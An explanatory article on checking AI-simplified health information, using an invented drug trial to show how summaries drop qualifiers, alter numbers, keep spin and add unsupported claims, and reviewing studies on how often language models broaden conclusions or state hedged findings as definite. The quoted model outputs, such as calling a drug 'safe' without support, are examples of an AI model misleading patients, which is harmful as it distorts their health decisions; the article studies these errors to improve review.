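# Checking the factual accuracy of AI-simplified health information with medical experts and LLM judges

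## What AI simplification does and what there is to check

Medical text simplification means rewriting a professional health document in language a patient can follow. Clinicians and science writers have long done this by hand for hospital leaflets and public websites such as MedlinePlus. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it in seconds for almost any document.

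When a model simplifies health information, it can change a number, drop a warning, or add a claim the original does not support, and the result usually reads just as smoothly. Checkers therefore start by comparing the *source text*, the professional document, with the *simplified text*, the plain-language version for patients or the public. Sometimes they also have to consult the medical evidence.

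### Which texts, and why

Much of the research concerns radiology reports. A radiologist writes the report for the clinician who ordered the scan, using anatomical terms the clinician will know. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies with a total of 12,922 simplified reports in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*. Lay readers rated their own understanding at about 2 out of 5 for the originals and 4 out of 5 for the simplified versions.

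Researchers have tried AI simplification on many kinds of patient documents. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* covers an MRI report, a CT report, an operation report, a pathology report and a discharge summary. Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, worked on clinic reports for older patients, whose multiple illnesses and many medicines complicate their treatment plans. Discharge letters are also demanding, because a patient going home needs to know the diagnoses, treatments and follow-up instructions. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* lists these as the contents of a patient-friendly version.

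Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had models summarise 200 clinical trials for patients, healthcare providers and payers. Trial abstracts differ from scan reports because they describe a group rather than one person. A simplified scan report can fairly say "you have a small cyst", but any sentence with "you" in a simplified abstract applies findings about a group to the reader, which the abstract may not support.

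Many patient leaflets are too hard to read, even though they are written for patients. US bodies such as the American Medical Association recommend a sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of an 11- or 12-year-old. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that found leaflets written at an eighth- to fifteenth-grade level, with no improvement between 2001 and 2022. According to Alabed and colleagues, the average reading age in the UK is about 9, and 40% of adults struggle with health content.

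Meanwhile, the law has given patients access to the professional documents themselves. In the United States, rules under the 21st Century Cures Act, which have applied since April 2021, treat a blanket policy of withholding results as likely "information blocking". Data protection law gives patients in the UK and the EU a right to their records, and UK patients can view test results in the NHS App. According to *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Italy's national electronic record includes radiology reports.

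Patients often read these documents alone. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analysed a 2024 national survey of 6,045 US adults with recent test results. About 58% had seen a result online before hearing from their clinician, and a third of those understood it only "fairly well" or "poorly". Radiologists do not have time to write a second, plain version of every report, which is the practical reason for having a model do it.

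### What a model does to a sentence

Strictly, simplification differs from lay summarisation, which also shortens the text and so requires choosing what to leave out. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension*. It blurs in everyday use, because a person who asks a chatbot to "explain this simply" will usually get a text that is both plainer and shorter.

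*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams submitted systems for rewriting research abstracts. Three experts studied how human writers had dealt with individual difficult terms and sorted the replacements into five types. Xia, Unde and colleagues (2025), in *JEBS*, then counted 21,595 such replacements in the human-written versions of 400 abstracts.

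| Operation | What happens to the difficult term | Example | Share of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | A familiar synonym takes its place | "myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | 65% |
| Explain | The term stays and a definition follows | "duodenum" gains "the first part of the small intestine" | 19% |
| Omit | The term goes and the sentence closes up | the name of a laboratory method disappears | 9% |
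| Generalise | A broader category takes its place | "nucleic acid amplification test" becomes "lab test" | 6% |
| Exemplify | The term stays and familiar examples follow | "neurodegenerative diseases" gains "such as Parkinson's" | under 1% |

Each simplification operation can fail in a different way. Substitution fails when the synonym does not mean quite the same thing. For example, a "significant" difference in a trial is one that chance alone would seldom produce, so "important" is a poor replacement. For generalisation, Xia and colleagues give the example of pars plana vitrectomy, a type of eye surgery. Calling it "surgery" is harmless when the procedure is incidental, but useless when the study compares it with another type of surgery. For exemplification, they give the nitrosoureas, a class of drugs that becomes no clearer when a writer lists carmustine, lomustine and streptozotocin.

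The shares in the table come from careful human writers who worked sentence by sentence, and models given a whole document behave differently. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) found that LLMs without special training rely too much on deletion. That work used general texts, so the size of the effect in medicine is uncertain. But a deletion is harder for readers to notice than an odd synonym, because it leaves no trace in the simplified text.

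Explanation raises a different problem because it adds material that the source text doesn't contain. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators examined 200 human-written plain-language summaries of medical reviews. They found that 44% of the sentences were added explanation, and that 66% of those could not be checked against the abstract. An *explanation claim* is a definition, example or piece of background that helps the reader but is absent from the source text. Such claims are a normal part of good plain writing, so comparing a simplified text with its source is not enough to check it.

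### An invented trial

Drug X does not exist, and neither does the trial in this abstract:

> Adults over 65 took drug X or placebo for two years, with 2,000 people in each group. Stroke occurred in 2.0% of the drug X group and 3.0% of the placebo group (relative risk 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.99). Major bleeding occurred in 2.5% and 1.5%.

Suppose a model turns it into one sentence:

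> Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe.

*Absolute risk* is the chance of an event in a group over a stated time. In the placebo group, 60 of 2,000 people (3.0%) had a stroke, compared with 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) in the drug group. The difference is one percentage point, or 10 fewer strokes for every 1,000 people who take the drug for two years, so 100 people have to take it for that long for one of them to avoid a stroke.

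*Relative risk* is the absolute risk on the drug divided by the absolute risk on placebo, here 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67. "By a third" is therefore correct, but it makes the benefit look larger than the absolute difference does. If 30% of the placebo group and 20% of the drug group had strokes, the relative risk would still be 0.67, but the drug would spare 100 people in every 1,000. A reader who sees only "a third" cannot tell which of these two benefits the drug has.

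The *confidence interval* expresses how far the result could be off through chance. The 0.67 rests on 100 strokes in all, and a second trial of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated trials, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a relative risk the usual method works on the logarithm:

ln(0.667) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/2000 + 1/60 − 1/2000) = −0.405 ± 0.395

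Converted back from logarithms, the ends of the interval are relative risks of 0.45 and 0.99, so it only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect. If 30 in 1,000 people have a stroke without the drug, the drug could prevent about 16 of those strokes at the lower end and hardly any at the upper end, and the word "cuts" doesn't convey that uncertainty.

Fifty people on the drug had a major bleed, compared with 30 on placebo, which is 10 more per 1,000 over the two years. So for every 1,000 people who take drug X, about 10 avoid a stroke and about 10 have a major bleed they otherwise would not have had. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the patient and on how bad the strokes and bleeds are. Nothing in the abstract supports calling the drug safe.

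### Faithful, true, complete

*Faithfulness* is whether the simplified text contains only what the source text supports. *Factuality* is whether a statement is true by current medical evidence, whatever the source text contains. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse. *FaithBench* (2024), a test collection for errors in AI summaries, gives an example where they differ. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is true but unfaithful.

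A simplified text can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. For example, if a radiologist dictates "left wrist fracture" when the scan shows the right wrist is broken, the simplified text may read "you have broken your left wrist." Comparing the two texts will not reveal the error, though the patient will probably notice it.

Suppose a small trial of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, records no difference in heart attacks, and the simplified abstract reads "statins lower the risk of a heart attack". Wider evidence supports that sentence, but it is false as an account of this trial, and a reader would wrongly believe that the trial had added to the case for statins.

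There is a strong case for prioritizing faithfulness in clinical documents. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), a paper on composing discharge summaries from earlier notes, argues that unsupported material makes a summary less transparent even when it is true. Ondov and colleagues likewise told their raters to judge against the abstract, not medical consensus, partly because consensus can be a matter of opinion and partly to preserve each study's findings.

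But applied strictly, that rule would count every helpful definition as a fault. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, instead check claims that restate the source for faithfulness to it, and explanation claims for factuality against passages from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. This is more sensible for patient texts, but it requires someone to first decide which claims are which. You and Guo's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.43 on that decision, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

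The Drug X example shows why the line is hard to draw. A model might add that major bleeding means "bleeding serious enough to need hospital treatment". A medical reference work could confirm that as a general definition, but definitions vary between trials. The added definition would be wrong for this trial if it also counted a fall in blood count that needed no hospital stay.

The third property is *completeness*, whether the simplified text keeps what a patient needs from the source text. A faithful text can be incomplete. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* points out that copying the first three sentences of any document produces a faithful summary by definition. The sentence "In a trial of adults over 65, 2% of those on drug X had a stroke, against 3% on placebo" is faithful and, within the invented trial, true, but it leaves out the bleeding, which a patient needs to know about.

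How much information a simplified text should keep depends on what patients need, and raters need to know which standard they are applying. Ondov and colleagues' raters scored how much of the source information was kept, which suits a task where every sentence is rewritten. But a leaflet can omit the notation of a confidence interval and serve its reader well if it still conveys the uncertainty.

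The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. Krenn and colleagues use "content fidelity" to cover both correctness and completeness. "Hallucination" can mean a statement that is untrue or one that is unfaithful to the source, depending on the paper, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

Readability scores don't measure any of these properties. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula calculates a US school grade from the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe" has 13 words of one syllable each, which puts it at about grade 1.3. Dave (2026), in *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, makes the general point that a text can become easier to read without becoming safer.

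### Who does the comparing

An institution that uses a model to simplify health information can have the text checked before patients read it. A hospital can give each draft to an *expert reviewer*, a clinician or other medically trained person who compares the simplified text with the source. It can also use an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to rate or check text, often text written by another model. Chan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as their judge and compared its verdicts on faithfulness and factuality with those of three medical annotators. This was a sensible precaution, since the judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the text.

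Reviewing AI-simplified reports takes time. Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, describe a randomised trial in which 80% of the model's summaries needed substantial editing to remove speculative or overconfident statements. This editing contributed to median delays of roughly three to four days before patients received the simplified report. Where original reports are released immediately, patients may have them well before then.

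In a February and March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 41% of people who use AI for health information, or 13% of all US adults, had uploaded personal medical material such as test results or doctors' notes. These patients choose the model and word the request themselves, and no reviewer sees the answer. About 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to KFF figures in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

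Dave complains that researchers conflate these two situations. The letter responds to a study that imitated lay use by typing medical texts into public chatbots with simple prompts, then concluded that experts should review the output. That advice is reasonable for a publisher but doesn't help someone at home with a biopsy result. There is little evidence on home use. Naidu and colleagues call direct patient use largely unevaluated, and the low rates of clinically significant error in the radiology studies come from reports that researchers simplified with their own prompts.

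A patient's own impression is a weak substitute for review. In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health said they find the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). But when Chan and colleagues had 50 lay readers answer questions about the content of summaries and then rate their quality, the ratings did not correlate with the scores. Someone who pastes the drug X abstract into a chatbot has the bleeding figures on the same screen as the word "safe", but they have to be able to read the abstract to notice the conflict, and people who can do that seldom need the simplified version.

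## Dropped qualifiers and broadened conclusions

A *qualifier* is wording that limits a claim, for example by stating who took part in a study, for how long, or how sure its authors are. Simplification tends to remove qualifiers because sentences are usually shorter and clearer without them. If the simplified text then states a broader conclusion than the source text, this is called an *overgeneralisation*.

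The drug X abstract has so far contained only results. Suppose it ends with a conclusion:

> In adults over 65, two years of drug X may have lowered the risk of stroke compared with placebo.

### How a limited claim grows

A simplified summary can leave out who was studied, as in "Drug X may have lowered the risk of stroke." A 45-year-old reading this has no reason to think the trial studied a different age group. Strokes are much rarer at that age, so even if the drug still lowered the risk by a third, it would prevent strokes in far fewer than 10 people in 1,000. The trial has no data on how often the drug causes bleeding in 45-year-olds.

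A simplified version can drop the word "may", so that "In adults over 65, drug X may lower the risk of stroke" becomes "In adults over 65, drug X lowers the risk of stroke." In this example, the confidence interval only just excluded no effect, and "may" was the only word in the conclusion that conveyed this uncertainty.

A simplified version can change the past tense to the present. If a study of 4,000 people found that "drug X lowered the risk of stroke", changing this to "drug X lowers the risk of stroke" extends the finding to anyone who takes the drug now. This change is the hardest to notice and, on its own, is often harmless.

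Simplification can replace a number with a statement about a whole category. "Stroke occurred in 2.0% of the drug X group" becomes "people who take drug X avoid strokes". Linguists call such a sentence a *generic*. It is in the present tense and has no "some", "most" or "2%" to show how many people it covers. A reader could take it to mean that nearly everyone who takes the drug avoids a stroke. That would be true here, since 980 of every 1,000 people on drug X avoided one, but so did 970 of every 1,000 on placebo.

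Finally, a simplified version can turn a finding into advice, such as "People over 65 should take drug X to prevent strokes." That recommendation depends on a judgement, absent from the abstract, that preventing 10 strokes is worth causing 10 major bleeds.

### Measuring it in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured three of these changes: quantified claims becoming generic, past tense becoming present, and descriptions becoming advice. They tested ten models, four in wide use in January 2024 and six newer ones run in March 2025.

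The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. Some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Varying the prompts and settings produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee had two experts in corpus analysis and science communication code each text. A text counted as "generalised" if its result claims contained at least one of the three broad forms, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher recoded 100 texts without knowing their source, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). Peters and Chin-Yee mention blinding only for this third coder, so the two main coders may have known which texts a model had written.

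The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
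| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The headline range of 26–73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 is what remains after subtracting the 20% of abstracts that were already broad.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse and that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced generalised conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, and its estimated effect was almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the six models that did differ. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but neither meets the stricter 0.025 threshold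 that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this analysis. The Claude models broadened conclusions less than most, but the results don't show that they kept to the source.

Most of the broadening turned quantified claims into generics. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo did this in 25.5% of its summaries of the 200 abstracts, changed the tense in 20.5%, and turned claims into advice in 2.5%. Models also narrowed broad claims, but much less often.

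A 26-week trial compared two dose levels of weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, with placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug improved blood sugar control but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. This omits the doses, the placebo comparison and the trial's length, and adds the claim that the drug is safe.

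### The comparison with human experts

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts digest new research for clinicians. These human summaries were about as likely as the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

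An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the human summaries were broad, their odds would be 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the AI summaries, or a share of about 68%, which is a little over twice as many, not five times. The 4.85 is also a pooled figure, and the ratios for individual models varied widely, including about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

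### Settings and prompts

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the most predictable setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. A hospital that builds its own simplification tool can often choose this setting, but a patient using a chatbot app usually can't.

Across the models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the accuracy prompt works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They did not test that explanation, and they tried only one wording, so the safer conclusion is that a general request for accuracy does not protect against overgeneralising. An instruction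 to keep the studied group and the length of the trial in the summary might do better, but it needs its own test.

They also suggest that the overall tendency may come from training. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a careful one. This is plausible, but the study could not test it.

### Is every broad sentence a mistake?

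Peters and Chin-Yee judged claims against the wording of the original and did not assess whether a broader claim was warranted. They acknowledge this, and add that warranted generalisations are a necessary part of science and of explaining it to the public. By their standard, the simplified statin abstract from the earlier example is an overgeneralisation, even though it is true of statins in general.

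*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from the lead author's university, Utrecht, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study had measured only whether conclusions were broader than the source.

Grawitch takes the objection further in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious scientific writing and that the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go beyond them. Readers expect a summary to do some interpreting, so a departure from the abstract may only show that the two texts serve different purposes. The human comparison has a similar weakness, because *Journal Watch* authors are experts writing for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that university press officers, for example, might overgeneralise more.

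Grawitch's objection holds for many changes of tense, since a patient loses little when "was associated with" becomes "is associated with". It is weaker for dulaglutide, where the model dropped the duration and called the drug safe. It also assumes that whoever interprets the finding knows the rest of the evidence, and a model given only one abstract may lack that evidence.

There is also evidence that abstracts are a lenient standard for checking simplified texts. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result in each section. In six of the eight, including the journal *Healthcare*, the claim was weakest in the discussion. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because the aim was to learn how a model would read the papers. If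 abstracts do overstate findings, a simplified text can keep all of its source's caution and still be too confident. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise found that 88 of the 100 original abstracts from multidisciplinary journals contained a generalised conclusion.

### How patients read a generic sentence

How much harm a generic does depends on how people read it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people, to rate how widely each conclusion applied. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions.

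Biomedical researchers rated the generics about half a point narrower than lay readers did, and psychologists about a third of a point narrower. Experts from other fields did not differ from lay readers, so the narrower ratings seem to come from knowing the field rather than from advanced education in general. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics a quarter of a point broader than lay readers did, and DeepSeek half a point broader.

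These differences are modest, but they matter for checking because a clinician who reviews "drug X lowers the risk of stroke" will probably read it more narrowly than a patient will, and so may approve a sentence that misleads patients.

The results also weaken the case for one of the 2025 paper's remedies, which was for developers to make their systems summarise studies in the past tense. Lay readers took past-tense conclusions to apply almost as widely as generics. A 45-year-old who reads "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke" may therefore still assume the result applies to them, unless the sentence also says who took the drug.

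When asked which wording would best report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time.

The sample may understate the problem for patients. Of the 192 lay readers, 179 had a bachelor's degree, well above the sixth-grade target for leaflets. They also saw single sentences with no surrounding text.

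### Lost hedges in clinical documents

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broadly a claim applies, not how certain it sounds, so a summary containing "may" could still count as an overgeneralisation. In scan reports and discharge letters, certainty often matters more than breadth. For example, changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" may lead to antibiotics instead of another scan.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and extracted 9,184 pairs, each a cue such as "possible" and the finding it applies to. They sorted the cues into five levels, from clear absence ("no evidence of") through "likely" and "possible" to unresolved findings and things a doctor still wants to check. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then rewrote the documents for patients or summarised them for clinicians.

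Patient-friendly rewriting did worse. When a finding survived the rewriting, the models kept its level of certainty only 34–39% of the time, stated it as definite 43–45% of the time, and made it more cautious 2% of the time or less. Instructing the models to preserve hedged statements raised the share of findings that kept their level of certainty to 43–48%, compared with 56–63% for clinician summaries given the same instruction.

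The percentages are approximate. Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with fixed rules, and two of them judged 82% of a sample to be correct. About a third of the pairs are plain denials, such as "no pneumonia", rather than hedges. Automatic matching may also have missed some good paraphrases, such as "the doctors aren't sure yet" for "indeterminate". But these problems don't easily explain why patient versions did worse than clinician versions under every model and prompt, or why the errors so often made the text more certain.

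### Do current models still do it?

The models in these tests are old, and nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study at full scale on the strongest models of late 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably find the same broadening, but this was only one article, and Grawitch calls the test anecdotal.

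The best evidence on frontier models comes from a related task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The systems often described a published paper as nearly answering the question when it differed in several key ways. On questions from newly accepted papers, 34 of 43 such descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34.

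This test covers research assistance, so it doesn't give an error rate for patient texts. It does show that stronger models still overstate what studies established, and that they can often detect the overstatement when checking is a separate task. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right level of certainty 78% of the time when asked directly, but preserved that level in only 39% of the findings it kept when rewriting for patients. It is reasonable to assume the pattern persists in some form and to check for it in a separate step after rewriting.

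### The limiting-phrase check

A reviewer who reads only the simplified text will seldom notice a missing qualifier, because the sentence is complete without it. Reviewers can catch these omissions by listing every phrase in the source text that limits a claim, then looking for each one in the simplified text. The table shows this check for the first half of "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe".

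| Limiting phrase in the source | In the simplified text | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "adults over 65" | gone; "your" covers any reader | "people over 65" |
| "compared with placebo" | gone | "or a dummy pill" |
| "two years" | gone | "for two years" |
| "2.0%" and "3.0%" | only "a third" remains | "20 in every 1,000" and "30 in every 1,000" |
| "0.45 to 0.99" | gone | "the benefit could be very small" |
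| "may have lowered" | "cuts" | "may lower" |

Put together, the repairs give:

> In one trial, people over 65 took drug X or a dummy pill for two years. About 20 in every 1,000 people on drug X had a stroke, compared with 30 in every 1,000 on the dummy pill. The drug may lower the risk of stroke, but the benefit could be very small.

This version is four times as long as the original sentence, which is the main drawback of keeping qualifiers. Some phrases can be cut, and for each one left out, the reviewer can ask whether a patient might reach a different conclusion about their own case without it. The confidence interval notation can be dropped if the text still conveys the uncertainty.

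Each qualifying phrase should be listed with the claim it limits. "Drug X cuts strokes and may be safe" still contains "may", but it is attached to the wrong claim, and a search for the word alone would miss the error. One hedge can also cover two findings, as in "possible pneumonia or fluid", where both need to stay uncertain.

Du and colleagues' list of cue words for uncertainty is a useful starting point for scan reports and letters. It includes "likely", "suspicious for", "may represent", "cannot exclude", "indeterminate" and "rule out", and the question mark that doctors write after a suspected diagnosis. A reviewer should still read the whole source, since no fixed list will contain every way of expressing doubt.

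The person checking for these changes needs to know the field. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) found that outside readers could point to passages that were still too difficult, but that expert editing was needed to maintain the scope and strength of the claims. A reviewer can also ask a model questions about certainty, such as whether the summary has dropped a "may" or "suggests".

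The check only goes from the source to the simplified text, so it would not catch "and is safe", which matches no phrase in the abstract. It also does not flag the missing figures for major bleeding, because they are a separate finding and do not limit the claim about strokes. The repaired text therefore passes every row of the table even though it omits the bleeding.

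## Altered numbers, omissions and invented claims

Leaving the bleeding figures out of the drug X summary is an omission. The word "safe" in the original version is an *invented claim*, a statement that neither the source text nor medical evidence supports. Reviewers also need to check the numbers, because a summary can keep every qualifier and still get a figure wrong.

### Altered numbers

Some number errors are plain copying mistakes. For *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 2,000 summaries of 500 research abstracts for readers ranging from laypeople to medical experts. Two physicians then corrected the summaries using a list of 11 error types. The list's examples include a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg and 80 patients instead of 800.

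A reviewer can catch a copying mistake by comparing each figure with the source text. Converted figures take more work to check. The words "a third" appear nowhere in the drug X abstract, so the reviewer has to redo the division. The table shows several ways a simplified version could get the drug X figures wrong.

| Error | Simplified sentence | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | "Drug X cuts strokes by a third" | a relative change with no starting figure |
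| Misread ratio | "Drug X cuts strokes by 67%" | a reduction with the same digits as the relative risk |
| Reversed direction | "Drug X lowered major bleeding from 2.5% to 1.5%" | the right figures beside the wrong groups |
| No comparator | "2% of people on drug X had a stroke" | one figure where the source has two |
| No time span | "3 in 100 people over 65 will have a stroke" | a risk with no period attached |
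| Rounding | "About 2 in 100 people had major bleeding, with or without the drug" | equal figures where the source has unequal ones |
| Vague word | "Major bleeding was rare" | a frequency word with no number |

The 67% comes from mistaking the relative risk of 0.67 for the reduction, which doubles the benefit.

The bleeding result is easy to reverse because the abstract doesn't name the groups in the sentence "Major bleeding occurred in 2.5% and 1.5%." The reader has to take their order from the previous sentence. A model that gets the order wrong presents the drug's main harm as a second benefit.

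A missing time span matters most when the reader has another figure to compare with the risk. Doctors often quote stroke risk over ten years. If the placebo group's risk stayed constant, 3% over two years would be about 14% over ten. A patient who mistook the 3% for a ten-year figure would underestimate the ten-year risk by a factor of nearly five.

Rounding can hide a difference between two groups even when each rounded figure is fair. Bleeding rates of 2.5% and 1.5% are both half a percentage point from 2%, so "about 2 in 100" is a reasonable description of either. If a summary uses it for both, readers can't see that one group had more bleeding.

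A sentence can also mislead when its arithmetic is correct. "Drug X cuts strokes by a third and raises the risk of major bleeding by one percentage point" gives the benefit as a relative change and the harm as an absolute one. Both changes amount to 10 people in 1,000, and the bleeding risk rises by two-thirds in relative terms. Giving both as counts out of 1,000 over the same two years avoids this.

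### Results that may be due to chance

The stroke result for drug X was barely statistically significant. If 41 people on the drug had had a stroke instead of 40, the confidence interval would have run from 0.46 to 1.01, and the benefit would not have been significant. But the stroke rate in the drug group would have been 2.05% instead of 2.0%, so a model might well write "drug X lowers the risk of stroke" in either case.

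Sometimes the original abstract already oversells the result. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied *spin*, wording that makes a treatment look better than the evidence does. It used 30 cancer trial abstracts that drew a favourable conclusion although the main result was not significant, along with versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin.

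One of these trials compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 patients. The main result was a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). This ratio compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, and values below 1 favour treatment A. The original conclusion described treatment A as "at least as effective" as the alternative, with results slightly in its favour. The rewritten conclusion was that treatment A was not more effective.

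Yun and colleagues had 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simplify versions of abstracts with and without spin for a fifth-grader. Three models then rated each summary from 0 to 10 on how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher on average, so the simplified text had kept the spin.

It is harder to tell how much this would affect patients. No human readers rated the summaries, and the size of the gap depended more on which model rated them than on which model wrote them. In the earlier study, spin raised clinicians' and cancer researchers' ratings of the original abstracts by only 0.71 points.

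A summary with this fault may match the abstract's conclusion, so the reviewer has to compare it with the results. One sign is a verb such as "helps" or "works" where the confidence interval for a ratio includes 1. The opposite claim can also be too strong. The breast cancer result is compatible with progression being 26% slower or 14% faster, so both "treatment A does not work better" and the rewritten abstract go beyond the data. "The trial could not show whether treatment A works better" is more accurate.

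### Putting risks into words

European guidance on medicine leaflets uses "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people and "common" for those that affect 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Major bleeding in 2.5% of the drug X group is therefore common, and calling it rare understates the risk at least 25-fold. Most patients don't know these definitions, and people interpret the same word very differently.

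Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine models turn probabilities into words. In each case, they gave the model 100 simulated estimates of how likely something was, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. Some sets of estimates clustered tightly and others were more spread out. The model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

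The calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model uses stronger words for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model passed 0.40. The models mostly chose mid-range phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how widely the estimates were spread.

The certainty scores depend partly on the definition of uncertainty. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates. Giving the models the summary figures directly did not help, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

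A model can score well by keeping its probability phrases in the right order even if they are all too strong. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the phrases with their published probability ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood. Such text could make a patient worry too much about a side effect or expect too much from a treatment.

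The study is of limited use for side effects. The lowest central probability it tested was 5%, twice the rate of major bleeding on drug X, and many serious side effects are far rarer. Most of the models were also small, and all had to choose from a fixed list, unlike a model writing freely. Until someone tests smaller risks, it is safest to put a number beside every frequency word, as in "uncommon (about 5 in every 1,000 people)".

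### Omissions

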